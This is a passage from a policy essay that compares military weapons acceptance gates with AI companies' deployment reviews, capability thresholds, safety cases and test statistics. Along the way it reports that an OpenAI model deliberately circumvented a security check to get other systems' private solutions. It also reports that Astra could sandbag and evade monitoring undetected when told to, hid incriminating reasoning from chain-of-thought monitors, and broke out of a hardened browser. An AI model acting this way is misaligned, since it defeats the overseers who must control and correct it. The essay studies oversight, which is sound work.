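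In another case, a security check blocked the model when it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and the model deliberately worked around the check. OpenAI concluded that its controls should have assessed sequences of actions instead of single actions, because a long series of individually acceptable actions can lead to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows each whole session and can pause it. When staff replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious circumvention.

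This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and it gives no count of sessions or failures. The replay is also a weak test of how the safeguards would handle something new, because OpenAI had designed them in response to the same incidents. Its admission that the earlier tests missed important failures is more credible, since it had little to gain from inventing that.

A gate before staff use would not have stopped this model if reviewers had relied on the existing tests. But the limits on that first period of use helped OpenAI notice the failures and withdraw access before many people depended on the model. A sensible gate at this point would therefore approve only a small, monitored trial and require another decision before wider use. OpenAI did something close to this for its Astra model when it introduced a mandatory evaluation of alignment, meaning how far the model behaves as its developers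 intend, before *broader* internal deployment.

Its November policy requires, as a general rule, a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before a model moves from research to staff use or from staff use to release. The table follows the account in 日本時事新聞. Classifiers here are programs that judge requests or actions and block dangerous ones.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections | Checks before the stage begins |
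|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring | No stage review, since this is the first stage |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work outside those systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model, including replays of past coding work |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact | More safety tests, automated attacks, a review of alerts from staff use and, for the most capable models, outside testers |

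OpenAI treats the move to staff use as a large change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Isolation then protects much less, and the company has to rely more on the model behaving well. This is a strong argument for a review just before staff use begins. The policy is less definite about who decides. An internal safety advisory group *may* examine the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

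A review before staff use matters even more if some models are never released. A developer that reviews models only before release would never have to review those models, even though one of them might be its most capable.

The best objection to this gate is that staff use produces the evidence a reviewer needs. OpenAI could not have built its new tests without first seeing the failures, so a reviewer who demanded proof of safety before any use might never get it. The objection holds against a gate that allows only full use or none, but it is weaker against one that caps the number of users, the systems the model can access and the length of the trial. The F-35's first production batch had the same purpose as such a trial, and it shows why those caps need to be numerical. "Limited" use can otherwise grow until there is little left to decide at the next review.

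### Before release

A reviewer who assesses a model just before release can use results from training, tests and months of staff use. A review at this point can still prevent misuse by outsiders and failures in settings that staff never tried. If the model's weights will be downloadable, this is the last review that can prevent harm.

This is also where the billion-dollar example applies most directly. The developer has already paid for training, and release costs little by comparison, so an unbiased reviewer will approve any model whose benefits exceed its expected harms by even a small margin. That may be fine when the model is merely disappointing. It is more worrying when the harms are large but uncertain, because the size of the margin then depends on someone's judgement, and the company starts to earn its money back as soon as the model is approved. A government review in the last 30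 days before release would begin under much the same pressure.

A reviewer can regain some leverage by approving a release only for certain users. OpenAI's Daybreak program for cyber defense and its Rosalind program for the life sciences give vetted specialists access to model capabilities that the company restricts for everyone else. This reduces the risk of misuse, but a model can still behave badly on its own even when the specialist using it has good intentions.

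Much public discussion of AI gates concerns the last one, before deployment, and a rule's wording can leave out the earlier ones. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory alignment evaluations before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. If a law defined deployment as release to customers, a company could comply and still give an untested model to thousands of employees.

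### Launch dates or capability levels

A company holds reviews before staff use and before release because it wants to do something new with a model. It could also hold reviews at fixed dates, or whenever a model reaches a certain level of ability. Dates and launches are hard to dispute, because everyone can see that a quarter has ended or that a product is about to go on sale. But they are only loosely related to danger. A quarterly review may come a week before a large jump in ability, and a launch review may come months after the model became risky to run.

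OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its requirements on both launches and capability thresholds. If a model reaches the High level, the company will not deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model still in development reaches the Critical level, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. On paper, this second rule covers models used only internally, which the first rule does not.

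Astra was the first model that OpenAI classified as Critical, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company first judged that the model might be this capable, then confirmed it in September 2026 after gathering more evidence. One problem with capability gates is that a developer usually confirms that a model has crossed a threshold by testing a model that has already crossed it. To prevent harm before that confirmation, stronger safeguards have to begin when a crossing looks likely. OpenAI had paused some training before it was sure.

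In late November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed capability gates for the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind. McNicol's work on weapons budgets gives that concern some support, since it found that promises were most optimistic where competition was strongest.

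They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Developers can calculate perplexity on any saved copy of a model with little computation, so a threshold could stop a training run for review halfway through instead of waiting for a product. But perplexity is a poor guide to what a model will do with tools over several days. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a gate based on perplexity alone could miss the kind of change that surprised OpenAI in its long-running model.

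In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post, Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That fairly describes the ceiling, because a limit that rises whenever safeguards improve will not hold AI at any particular level. But it is too harsh on the gates, because some models would fail them if a developer had to stop whenever people could no longer monitor its models. The more serious weakness is that, as Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored the rules.

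The F-35 program shows the risk of letting work continue while a review is pending. The decision to begin full-rate production depended on finishing the tests rather than on a date, which is how a capability gate should work. The tests ran late and delayed the decision, but the Pentagon kept buying aircraft every year. A threshold for AI would have the same fault if developers could keep training a model, or keep expanding its use among staff, while somebody worked out whether it had crossed the threshold.

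Capability thresholds also cover only the abilities that somebody thought to list. OpenAI's long-running model differed from earlier ones in its persistence, and the company had not designed its tests with that in mind. A review before staff use would happen whether or not anyone had foreseen the problem, and a small first trial would give reviewers a chance to discover it. So capability levels are better used to decide how demanding a review should be, and to trigger extra reviews during training, than to justify skipping the reviews before staff use and release.

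## What readiness levels and AI risk thresholds measure

A capability level can set how demanding a review should be only if the level is right. To get technology readiness levels right, weapons programs use a formal procedure called a technology readiness assessment. AI companies do something similar when they decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Weak evidence keeps the rating low in both cases, but a low rating holds a weapons program back and lets an AI model through.

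### How an assessment team assigns a level

GAO's *TRA Guide*, a 2020 handbook on technology readiness assessments, divides the work into five steps. The first is to plan the assessment and pick a team, ideally of specialists who have no stake in the program. The team then identifies the critical technologies among a large weapon's thousands of parts, most of which are ordinary. A technology is critical if it is new or used in a new way, and the weapon needs it to meet its requirements on time and within budget. A proven engine can therefore become critical again if the program puts it in an aircraft that flies much higher.

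A technology that the team leaves off the list never receives a readiness level, so a program can look ready because nobody assessed its hardest part. The Army's XM30 vehicle program went seven years without such a list.

The third step is to assess each technology on the list. The team collects test reports, analyses and design documents, works out what engineers tested and under what conditions, and compares that with the definition of each level. A missile seeker that has tracked targets only on a laboratory bench does not reach level 7, however well it did there, because level 7 requires a prototype in the real setting. The team then writes a report giving the levels and the evidence for them. Finally, officials use the report to decide at the gate and to plan the remaining work. GAO also advises on writing a maturation plan for each technology that falls short. FedTech's *What Is Technology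 Readiness?* (2020) notes, quoting GAO, that even a good assessment doesn't remove the risk, though it gives officials a realistic basis for discussing it.

### What the number leaves out

The levels are ordinal, meaning they rank technologies without measuring the distance between them, so averaging them can mislead. Suppose one missile has critical technologies at levels 4 and 9, and a rival missile has two at level 6. If a technology at level 4 needs eight more years of work and one at level 6 needs three, the rival will be ready five years sooner, even though its average is 6 and the first missile's is 6.5. The averages also depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If NASA had labelled level 4 as level 2 and given the lower levels smaller numbers, the order would be the same, but the averages would be 5.5 for the first missile and 6 for the rival. A reviewer who wants one number should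 ask for the lowest level in the system, because no relabelling that keeps the order can change which part is least mature.

A level also describes a single technology, and technologies that work separately may not work together. Ten technologies have 45 possible pairings, any of which could fail. GAO includes separate scales for integration and for whole-system readiness, so a program could report high levels for every part and still have most of its integration ahead of it. Integration can also take longer than planned. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* reports that program officials estimated in 2026 that fitting the Navy's Conventional Prompt Strike missile to its first destroyer was about nine months behind schedule. They attributed the delay to unforeseen problems in testing and production.

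A readiness level applies only to a stated environment. A sensor's success in a desert is little evidence of how it would work at sea. Definitions of the levels also vary. GAO's annual assessment requires an operational environment for level 7, but the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*, which credits GAO's guide, requires only a relevant one, so two engineers could both honestly report level 7 and mean different things.

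The Army had a disagreement of this kind with Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, the contractors on M-SHORAD Increment 3, a program to replace the Stinger anti-aircraft missile with a new short-range interceptor. In 2026 GAO reported that the program office had assessed all the critical technologies itself and found some of them less mature than the contractors said. None was fully mature. According to Breaking Defense, officials could not definitively explain the discrepancy, but thought the contractors might be "interpreting technology maturity in less restrictive terms".

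The two sides could plausibly have disagreed even if everyone acted in good faith. Somebody has to decide whether a test chamber that reproduces the heat of flight but not the vibration counts as a relevant environment, and a company hoping to sell the missile will find it easier to say yes. GAO gave no further detail, so outsiders can't tell whether the two sides were one level apart or three. Even one level could matter, because the Army plans to start production in early 2028, and GAO has found that moving up a level can take several years and gets harder near maturity. I would normally expect a program office to prefer the higher ratings, because lower ones put its own schedule in doubt.

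 A program office that reports lower ratings anyway is more believable for it.

### Why the scale cannot simply be copied

Researchers have tried to adapt the readiness scale to machine learning. In 2020, Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo rated AI technologies by generality as well as readiness, since a system may be reliable at one narrow task and still experimental at a broader version of it. In 2022, Lavin and colleagues proposed levels from 0 to 9 for machine learning systems, with a review at each level and a way to send a project back to an earlier one. Both schemes help people judge whether a system works well enough to use, but a frontier model can be worrying because it works very well.

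| | Weapon technology | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| What a higher level means | The technology is closer to working in the field | The model could do more harm |
| What follows from a higher level | The program may proceed | The developer must add safeguards or stop |
| What happens if the tests are too weak | The level stays low and the program waits | The level stays low and the model proceeds |

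The last row shows the most important difference. A contractor who wants a high readiness level has a reason to run more tests, while an AI developer who wants to stay below a threshold has a reason to run fewer, or to stop before finding the best way to bring out what the model can do.

OpenAI tries to correct for this in its Preparedness Framework. The company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, gives it the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what others could get the model to do. It also recognises that a model might deliberately underperform (sandbagging), and plans in that case to use a cautious upper estimate. This problem does not arise in testing a missile seeker. When OpenAI instructed its Astra model to underperform in evaluations and evade monitoring, the model could do so undetected, according to OpenAI's *Safety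 overview* (2026). OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall.

### One threshold from each company

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It reaches Critical if it opens a new kind of route. In cyber, for example, a model reaches High if it can automate a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI then requires security controls, protection against misuse before external release, and protection against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal use.

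Under the policy Anthropic had in May 2025, a model crossed one of the company's thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. Crossing it triggered a set of protections called ASL-3, which combined stronger security against theft of the model's weights with measures to block help with these weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it applied ASL-3 to the model that month because it could no longer rule this out.

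Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. One level in its September 2025 framework covers models that help attackers with high-impact cyberattacks enough that the additional expected harm is severe. Before general release of such a model, the company must write a safety case and an internal body must accept it.

All three thresholds depend on words such as "significantly" and "reasonably", which leave as much room for judgement as "relevant environment" does. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is one of the few that include a number. A model reaches it if, among other possibilities, it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. The number makes the threshold easier to check, but OpenAI calls this a *lagging* indicator. The acceleration that the threshold is meant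 to guard against would have lasted several months before anyone could confirm it.

OpenAI's process for assigning a level resembles a readiness assessment. Staff run automated tests with cutoff scores set in advance, collect the results in a Capabilities Report, and send it to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can ask experts to investigate further. The group makes an overall judgement and isn't bound by the cutoff scores.

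### Danger and protection

A weapons reviewer can learn much of what they need to know by asking how mature a technology is. An AI reviewer has to assess separately how much harm a model could do and how well the safeguards would prevent it. A weak model may be fine to release even with poor safeguards, while a very capable one may need safeguards that nobody has built yet.

OpenAI's Capabilities Report covers a model's danger, and a separate Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains. Astra shows why a single score for danger and protection would be hard to interpret. It was much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding and exploiting security flaws, but it was also better protected. According to OpenAI, in tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden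 cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

On those figures, Sol let through 41 percent of the requests and Astra 8.5 percent, or about a fifth as many. Whether that makes Astra safer depends on how much more harm its help would enable. If each successful request to Astra enabled more than about five times as much harm, the total harm from the same number of requests would be higher. Determined attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 percent of the time. Neither calculation estimates Astra's actual risk, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI adds classifiers, account checks and monitoring on top of refusals. But they show why even a large improvement in protection has to be compared with the increase in danger.

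OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch found the 2025 version clearer than the previous one, but objected that its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". This seems to be an accurate reading of the text. Two reviewers of the same Safeguards Report could disagree about whether a 91.5 percent refusal rate was sufficient, and nothing in the framework would settle the disagreement.

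The readiness scale may be more useful for safeguards than for dangers, because a higher level is again desirable and weak testing keeps the level low. A monitor that exists only as a design would rate near the bottom, one tested on realistic simulated work somewhere in the middle, and one that has caught real misconduct in daily use near the top. OpenAI has mid-level evidence of this kind for Astra's own behaviour. In its simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol did.

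The scale's limits would carry over too. Averaging the ratings for refusals and monitoring would be a mistake, because good refusals don't make up for a broken monitor if the danger is the model acting on its own. A safeguard's rating would also hold only for the model it was tested on. Astra has more control than Sol over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. The same monitor could therefore deserve a lower rating with Astra, the newer model.

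### When the Critical threshold began to bind

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High threshold for cyber. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the company had not kept its own safety commitments, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's framework is ambiguous enough to allow such disputes. It requires protection against a model's own misconduct for large-scale internal use at High, but explains the danger partly in terms of models that can also carry out long operations without direction. The requirement could therefore cover every High model or only the autonomous ones.

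At the Critical threshold, the framework was stricter and required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 the company had no model at this threshold and expected to update the framework before it had one.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, prompted partly by the Hugging Face breach, and a continuing hold on the largest planned run. Smaller training runs continued. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety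 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company also told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

Meanwhile, OpenAI kept testing. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark that tests whether a model can write attacks on known security flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data, so staff built a new version of the benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working on it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and took control of the computer running it. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and announced in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

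Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on when the rule took effect. If "halt further development" applied as soon as the company suspected that Astra was Critical, then continuing with smaller runs looks like a breach. If it applied only once the company had confirmed the level, there was almost nothing left to halt, because the confirmation came with the finding that the safeguards were good enough. The wording fits the second reading a little better, since under a separate provision of the framework staff must start work on safeguards when a model only appears likely to reach that level. However, the second reading lets the company decide when the rule takes effect.

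The Critical standard is also imprecise. In the September post, OpenAI wrote that safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra against hardened systems, and must rapidly detect and contain serious misconduct by the model. These requirements are reasonable, but they don't specify how robust the prevention or how rapid the response must be. The public learned of them in the same document as the verdict that Astra had met them.

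The threshold still made OpenAI slow down and spend money, even though it didn't define what would be enough. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it watched. It probably would not have accepted these burdens if it had regarded the threshold as a formality.

Anthropic reached a different conclusion the same month. It said its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The companies had different models and different rules, so both could be right, and outsiders can't infer much about which model is more dangerous from one company pausing and another not. They also can't use the federal government's threshold as a common standard, because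 it is classified.

There is a good case for revising a threshold after a model crosses it. OpenAI wrote its framework before it had seen a model like Astra, and some of what it learned in August justified stricter rules. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had missed some runs, including training runs, in which models used tools. Keeping the old text would have left that gap in place.

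A developer that revises its rules after seeing a model's test results already knows which version the model would pass. Exit criteria set at Milestone A avoid this problem because they come before the results. AI companies could get some of the same protection by applying stricter rules immediately and looser ones only from the next model onward. The model that prompted the revision would then still have to meet the old requirements, or the company would have to announce that it was granting a waiver.

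OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The public acknowledgement is the easiest condition for outsiders to check. The other two depend on OpenAI's judgement of how dangerous the models are and how well each company has protected them, and OpenAI would make that judgement just after a competitor had given it a reason to move faster.

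## How much evidence should be needed to pass

Even with a precise threshold, two reviewers who agree on every test result can reach opposite verdicts if one will pass a system only with proof that it is safe and the other will fail it only with proof that it is dangerous.

### Proving safety or proving danger

Suppose the Army wants a missile that hits at least 80 percent of its targets and can afford ten test launches. Both sides accept the usual statistical standard, which treats a claim as proved when results at least as strong as those observed would occur less than 5 percent of the time if the claim were false.

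If the reviewer has to prove that the missile is bad, it passes with only six hits out of ten. A missile that exactly met the 80 percent requirement would do that badly or worse in about 12 percent of such tests, so six hits don't prove that the missile falls short. If the developer has to prove that the missile is good, it fails even with ten hits out of ten, because a missile that hits 80 percent of the time would do that about 11 percent of the time. The developer would need 14 launches without a miss. With thousands of launches, the burden of proof would matter only for missiles very close to the requirement. Pentagon testers know about this problem, and the training material in DOT&E (2013), from the office of the director of operational test and evaluation, includes a tutorial on acceptance testing versus rejection testing.

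AI companies have recently shifted the burden of proof towards developers, at least in writing. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 before confirming the danger, because it could not rule it out. OpenAI adopted a similar rule in August 2026 for its most serious monitoring alerts. On-call teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Altman and Brockman's proposed capability thresholds would also put the burden on the developer.

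A deadline can shift the burden of proof back onto the people raising safety concerns. Two employees warned OpenAI executives that security was inadequate months before the company's models attacked outside organisations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. In effect, the employees had to prove there was a danger, and the proof came only with the attacks. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report.

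There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. It has the model, the staff and the computers to run tests, and it earns the profits while outsiders bear much of the harm. If the reviewer had to prove danger, a developer could improve its chances of approval by testing less. But nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never cause serious harm, so a rule that demanded such proof would also block models that find security flaws or help with medical research.

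A reviewer can choose a standard between these extremes by comparing the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a model is badly flawed, H the harm from approving a flawed model, and B the benefit lost by refusing a sound one. Approval is the better choice when (1 − p)B is greater than pH, which is the same as

p < B / (B + H)

If the harm from approving a badly flawed model equals the benefit from approving a sound one, the reviewer should approve any model that is more likely sound than flawed. If the harm is 49 times as large, the reviewer should approve only when the chance of a bad flaw is below 2 percent. A refusal usually delays release by weeks or months, so only the benefit from that period is lost, and the standard should be stricter than it first appears. Nobody can measure the harm in advance, and a company will underestimate it if it counts only its own losses.

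### Meeting the specification and working in the field

The Pentagon collects two kinds of test evidence. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specification, usually under controlled conditions. Under the legal definition that GAO quotes, operational testing is a field test "under realistic conditions" to find out whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat use by "typical military users". Suitability includes reliability, availability and compatibility with other equipment.

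The MALD-J is a small expendable aircraft that jams enemy radar and must navigate accurately to be effective. Every one launched in developmental testing met the accuracy requirement, according to *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, DOT&E's review of the Pentagon's 2013 tests. Several then had navigation errors in operational testing, over an open-air range with more demanding and realistic conditions. The causes are secret, but DOT&E concluded that developmental testing should have uncovered them. The same review describes a submarine sonar whose active mode could not work in strongly echoing water because of coding errors. Early tests missed the fault because they took place in easier conditions.

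A specification covers only the conditions written into it. DOT&E therefore wanted developmental testers to try systems on realistic missions, and wanted the requirements to cover the full range of conditions in which people would use the systems.

Better evidence helps only if somebody acts on it. DOT&E counted 44 programs with significant problems in 2013:

| What happened | Programs |
|---|---|
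| Testers first found the problem in operational testing | 12 |
| Developmental testers found the problem, and the program went into operational testing anyway | 10 |
| Early testers found the problem, and the program delayed operational testing to fix it | 6 |
| Early testers found the problem, and the program still had time to fix it | 16 |

Of the sixteen programs that knew about a problem and had already decided what to do, ten went ahead. More testing would not have helped those ten, because their managers already knew about the problem. The count leaves out programs without significant problems, so it doesn't show how often weapons in general fail.

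DOT&E's *State of Reliability* (2010) reports that operational testers found only about 75 percent of systems suitable over 25 years. *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"* (Fries, Cherry and colleagues, 2015) reports that half of 52 major systems fell short between 2006 and 2011. The passage concerns weapons that entered service without demonstrating adequate reliability. Developers had normally tested these systems for years before operational testing, so a good developmental record is fairly weak evidence of how a weapon will hold up in use.

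The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) suggests keeping a system out of operational testing until its estimated reliability, under conditions like those of real use, equals the requirement. A survey analysed by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) gives this some support. Programs that set and met reliability criteria for entering operational tests were far more likely to reach the required reliability in those tests. Well-run programs are probably also more likely to set such criteria, so the survey does not show how much the criteria themselves helped. Missing or unmet criteria would still be a useful warning sign for a reviewer. The Pentagon already requires a readiness review before any operational test, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, but many programs in IDA's survey had set no reliability criteria or had not met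 them.

Realistic testing takes time and money, which is the usual argument against requiring it. But GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) found that oversight by the director's office, which the Pentagon has since cut, had led to few significant disputes and limited increases in cost and schedule.

Most AI benchmarks are closer to developmental tests, since a model attempts set tasks and a program or person scores the answers. Monitored use by staff is closer to an operational test. The failures of OpenAI's long-running model appeared only in realistic use, as the MALD-J's navigation errors did.

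### What a safety case contains

A reviewer can't decide whether to approve a system from test scores alone. Somebody has to argue from the scores to a conclusion about a particular use, and a safety case sets out that argument in writing. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries later adopted them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that safety cases could help with both industry self-regulation and government regulation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call safety cases *defensible* arguments, which implies that somebody will challenge them.

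A safety case starts with a specific claim, such as "this model is safe enough for 100 engineers to use for coding for one month". The author breaks it into smaller claims, for example that the model rarely tries to exceed its instructions, that the monitor catches it when it does, and that staff can stop it before it causes serious damage. Each smaller claim has its own evidence and assumptions, so a reviewer can see which conclusions no longer hold if one assumption is wrong. If a new model's written reasoning reveals less, as Astra's does, the claim about the monitor loses support even if the others still hold.

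This structure also shows how doubts accumulate. If an argument needs all four of its steps and the reviewer is 95 percent sure of each, they should be only about 81 percent sure of the conclusion, however long the safety case is, assuming the doubts are unrelated.

The easiest safety case to make is that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm. OpenAI relied on this argument for years, writing in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Since Astra, that argument no longer works for cyberattacks. The developer of a model capable of them has to argue from its safeguards and behaviour, which is harder because safeguards can break and behaviour can change with circumstances.

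OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines describe what a safety case for a training run should include. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives the fullest account. Some of the evidence concerns the training itself. People and automated systems review the data, and AI agents look for badly designed tasks in which a model could score highly without doing what was intended. The team also tracks whether the model detects that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour. Other evidence concerns the protections, including results from people who keep trying to break them and signs that the monitors catch known kinds of misconduct. The company must keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions so that investigators can check the claims later.

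The guidelines also require evidence *against* the safety case. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then read the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the claims are valid. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected run.

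The dissenting report may be the most valuable of these requirements because it makes finding faults somebody's job, but it depends on employees feeling free to write it. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, including a former co-leader of its safety cases program, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni said in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in that claim, but they also knew from the inside how the company handled disagreement.

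OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because, it says, each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody could see at the level below. Aircraft engineers can use decades of data on how metal fatigues, but AI developers may be unable to assume that a new model fails in the same ways as the last one.

Other evidence suggests that the industry has far to go. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best policy earned about a third of the available points, and the median was 18 percent. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company could be safer or less safe than its policy suggests. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch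 reports quits* (2026), David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving in 2026, has called for the rigor of a nuclear plant and wrote that AI firms are not being "nearly careful enough".

As 卜 describes them, the guidelines also give no failure rate or level of confidence that would be enough to pass.

### What a clean test record proves

If a model fails with probability p on each use and the tests are independent, its chance of passing n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record. Statisticians call this rate a 95 percent upper bound, and for large n it is very close to 3/n.

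| Clean independent tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million daily uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

A developer with 30,000 clean tests has therefore ruled out, with reasonable confidence, any failure rate above 1 in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests are also consistent with 1,000 failures a day. That might be acceptable if the failures were badly formatted spreadsheets, but not if they were successful attacks on hospitals.

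A single failure raises the number of tests needed to support the same bound to about 47,000. After fixing the fault, the developer needs new tests and cannot count a rerun of the old ones as a clean record. A developer that kept fixing faults and rerunning the same tests would eventually pass them all, even if the model still failed often on everything else.

Counting clean tests doesn't work for very rare disasters. To show that a disaster happens at most once in a billion uses, testers would need 3 billion clean tests, which is 300 days of public use at 10 million uses a day. A developer can get further by testing its protections separately. If 30,000 clean tests show that the model misbehaves at most once in 10,000 uses, and a monitor catches all 300 examples of misbehaviour, which shows that it misses at most 1 in 100, the two results together suggest that at most about one use in a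 million leads to uncaught misbehaviour. Showing this directly would take 3 million clean tests. The combined estimate holds only if the monitor is as good at catching the model's real misbehaviour as it was at catching the examples.

### Flaws that no gate can see

A reviewer also needs to know how a gate affects all the models submitted to it. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 10 percent are badly flawed. The gate stops 80 percent of the flawed models, but also 10 percent of the sound ones.

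| | Badly flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Stopped | 80 | 90 | 170 |

The gate reduces the share of flawed models from 10 percent of those submitted to about 2.4 percent of those that pass. That is still above the 2 percent limit that applies when the harm is 49 times the benefit. More than half of the models the gate stops are sound, so developers would be right to complain that most refusals were mistakes, even when the gate is working as intended.

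The result also depends on the share of submitted models that are badly flawed. If that share were 25 percent, about the same as the share of weapons that operational testers have found unsuitable, then 6.9 percent of the models that passed would be badly flawed. Nobody knows the share for frontier models. It probably rises when developers try new training methods, so a test result that was good enough to pass an ordinary update may not be good enough to pass a new kind of model.

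A second gate helps much less when both gates miss the same flaws. If each gate misses 20 percent of flawed models, and their misses are unrelated, only 4 percent get past both. But suppose half of the models each gate misses have flaws that neither gate can detect. Those models make up 10 percent of all flawed models, and they all get through. Each gate misses one in nine of the rest. If those misses are unrelated, both gates miss about one in 81 of the rest, or roughly another 1 percent of the total. Together the gates miss about 11 percent, nearly three times as many as in the first calculation. If a third gate couldn't detect the shared flaws either, at least 10 percent would still get through.

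OpenAI's senior reviewers illustrate both effects. If three people with vetoes each had the error rates above and judged independently, together they would catch more than 99 percent of the flawed runs but also stop 27 percent of the sound ones. But they all read the same safety case, so if the tests behind it missed a flaw, all three are likely to miss it too. A dissenter who runs new tests would therefore add more than another senior reader. Similarly, the Air Force would have learned little about how MALD-J navigated in harder conditions from more launches in easy ones.

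### Why AI tests prove less than the numbers suggest

The 3/n rule assumes that tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the model behaves the same way in both. Each of these assumptions can fail for a frontier model.

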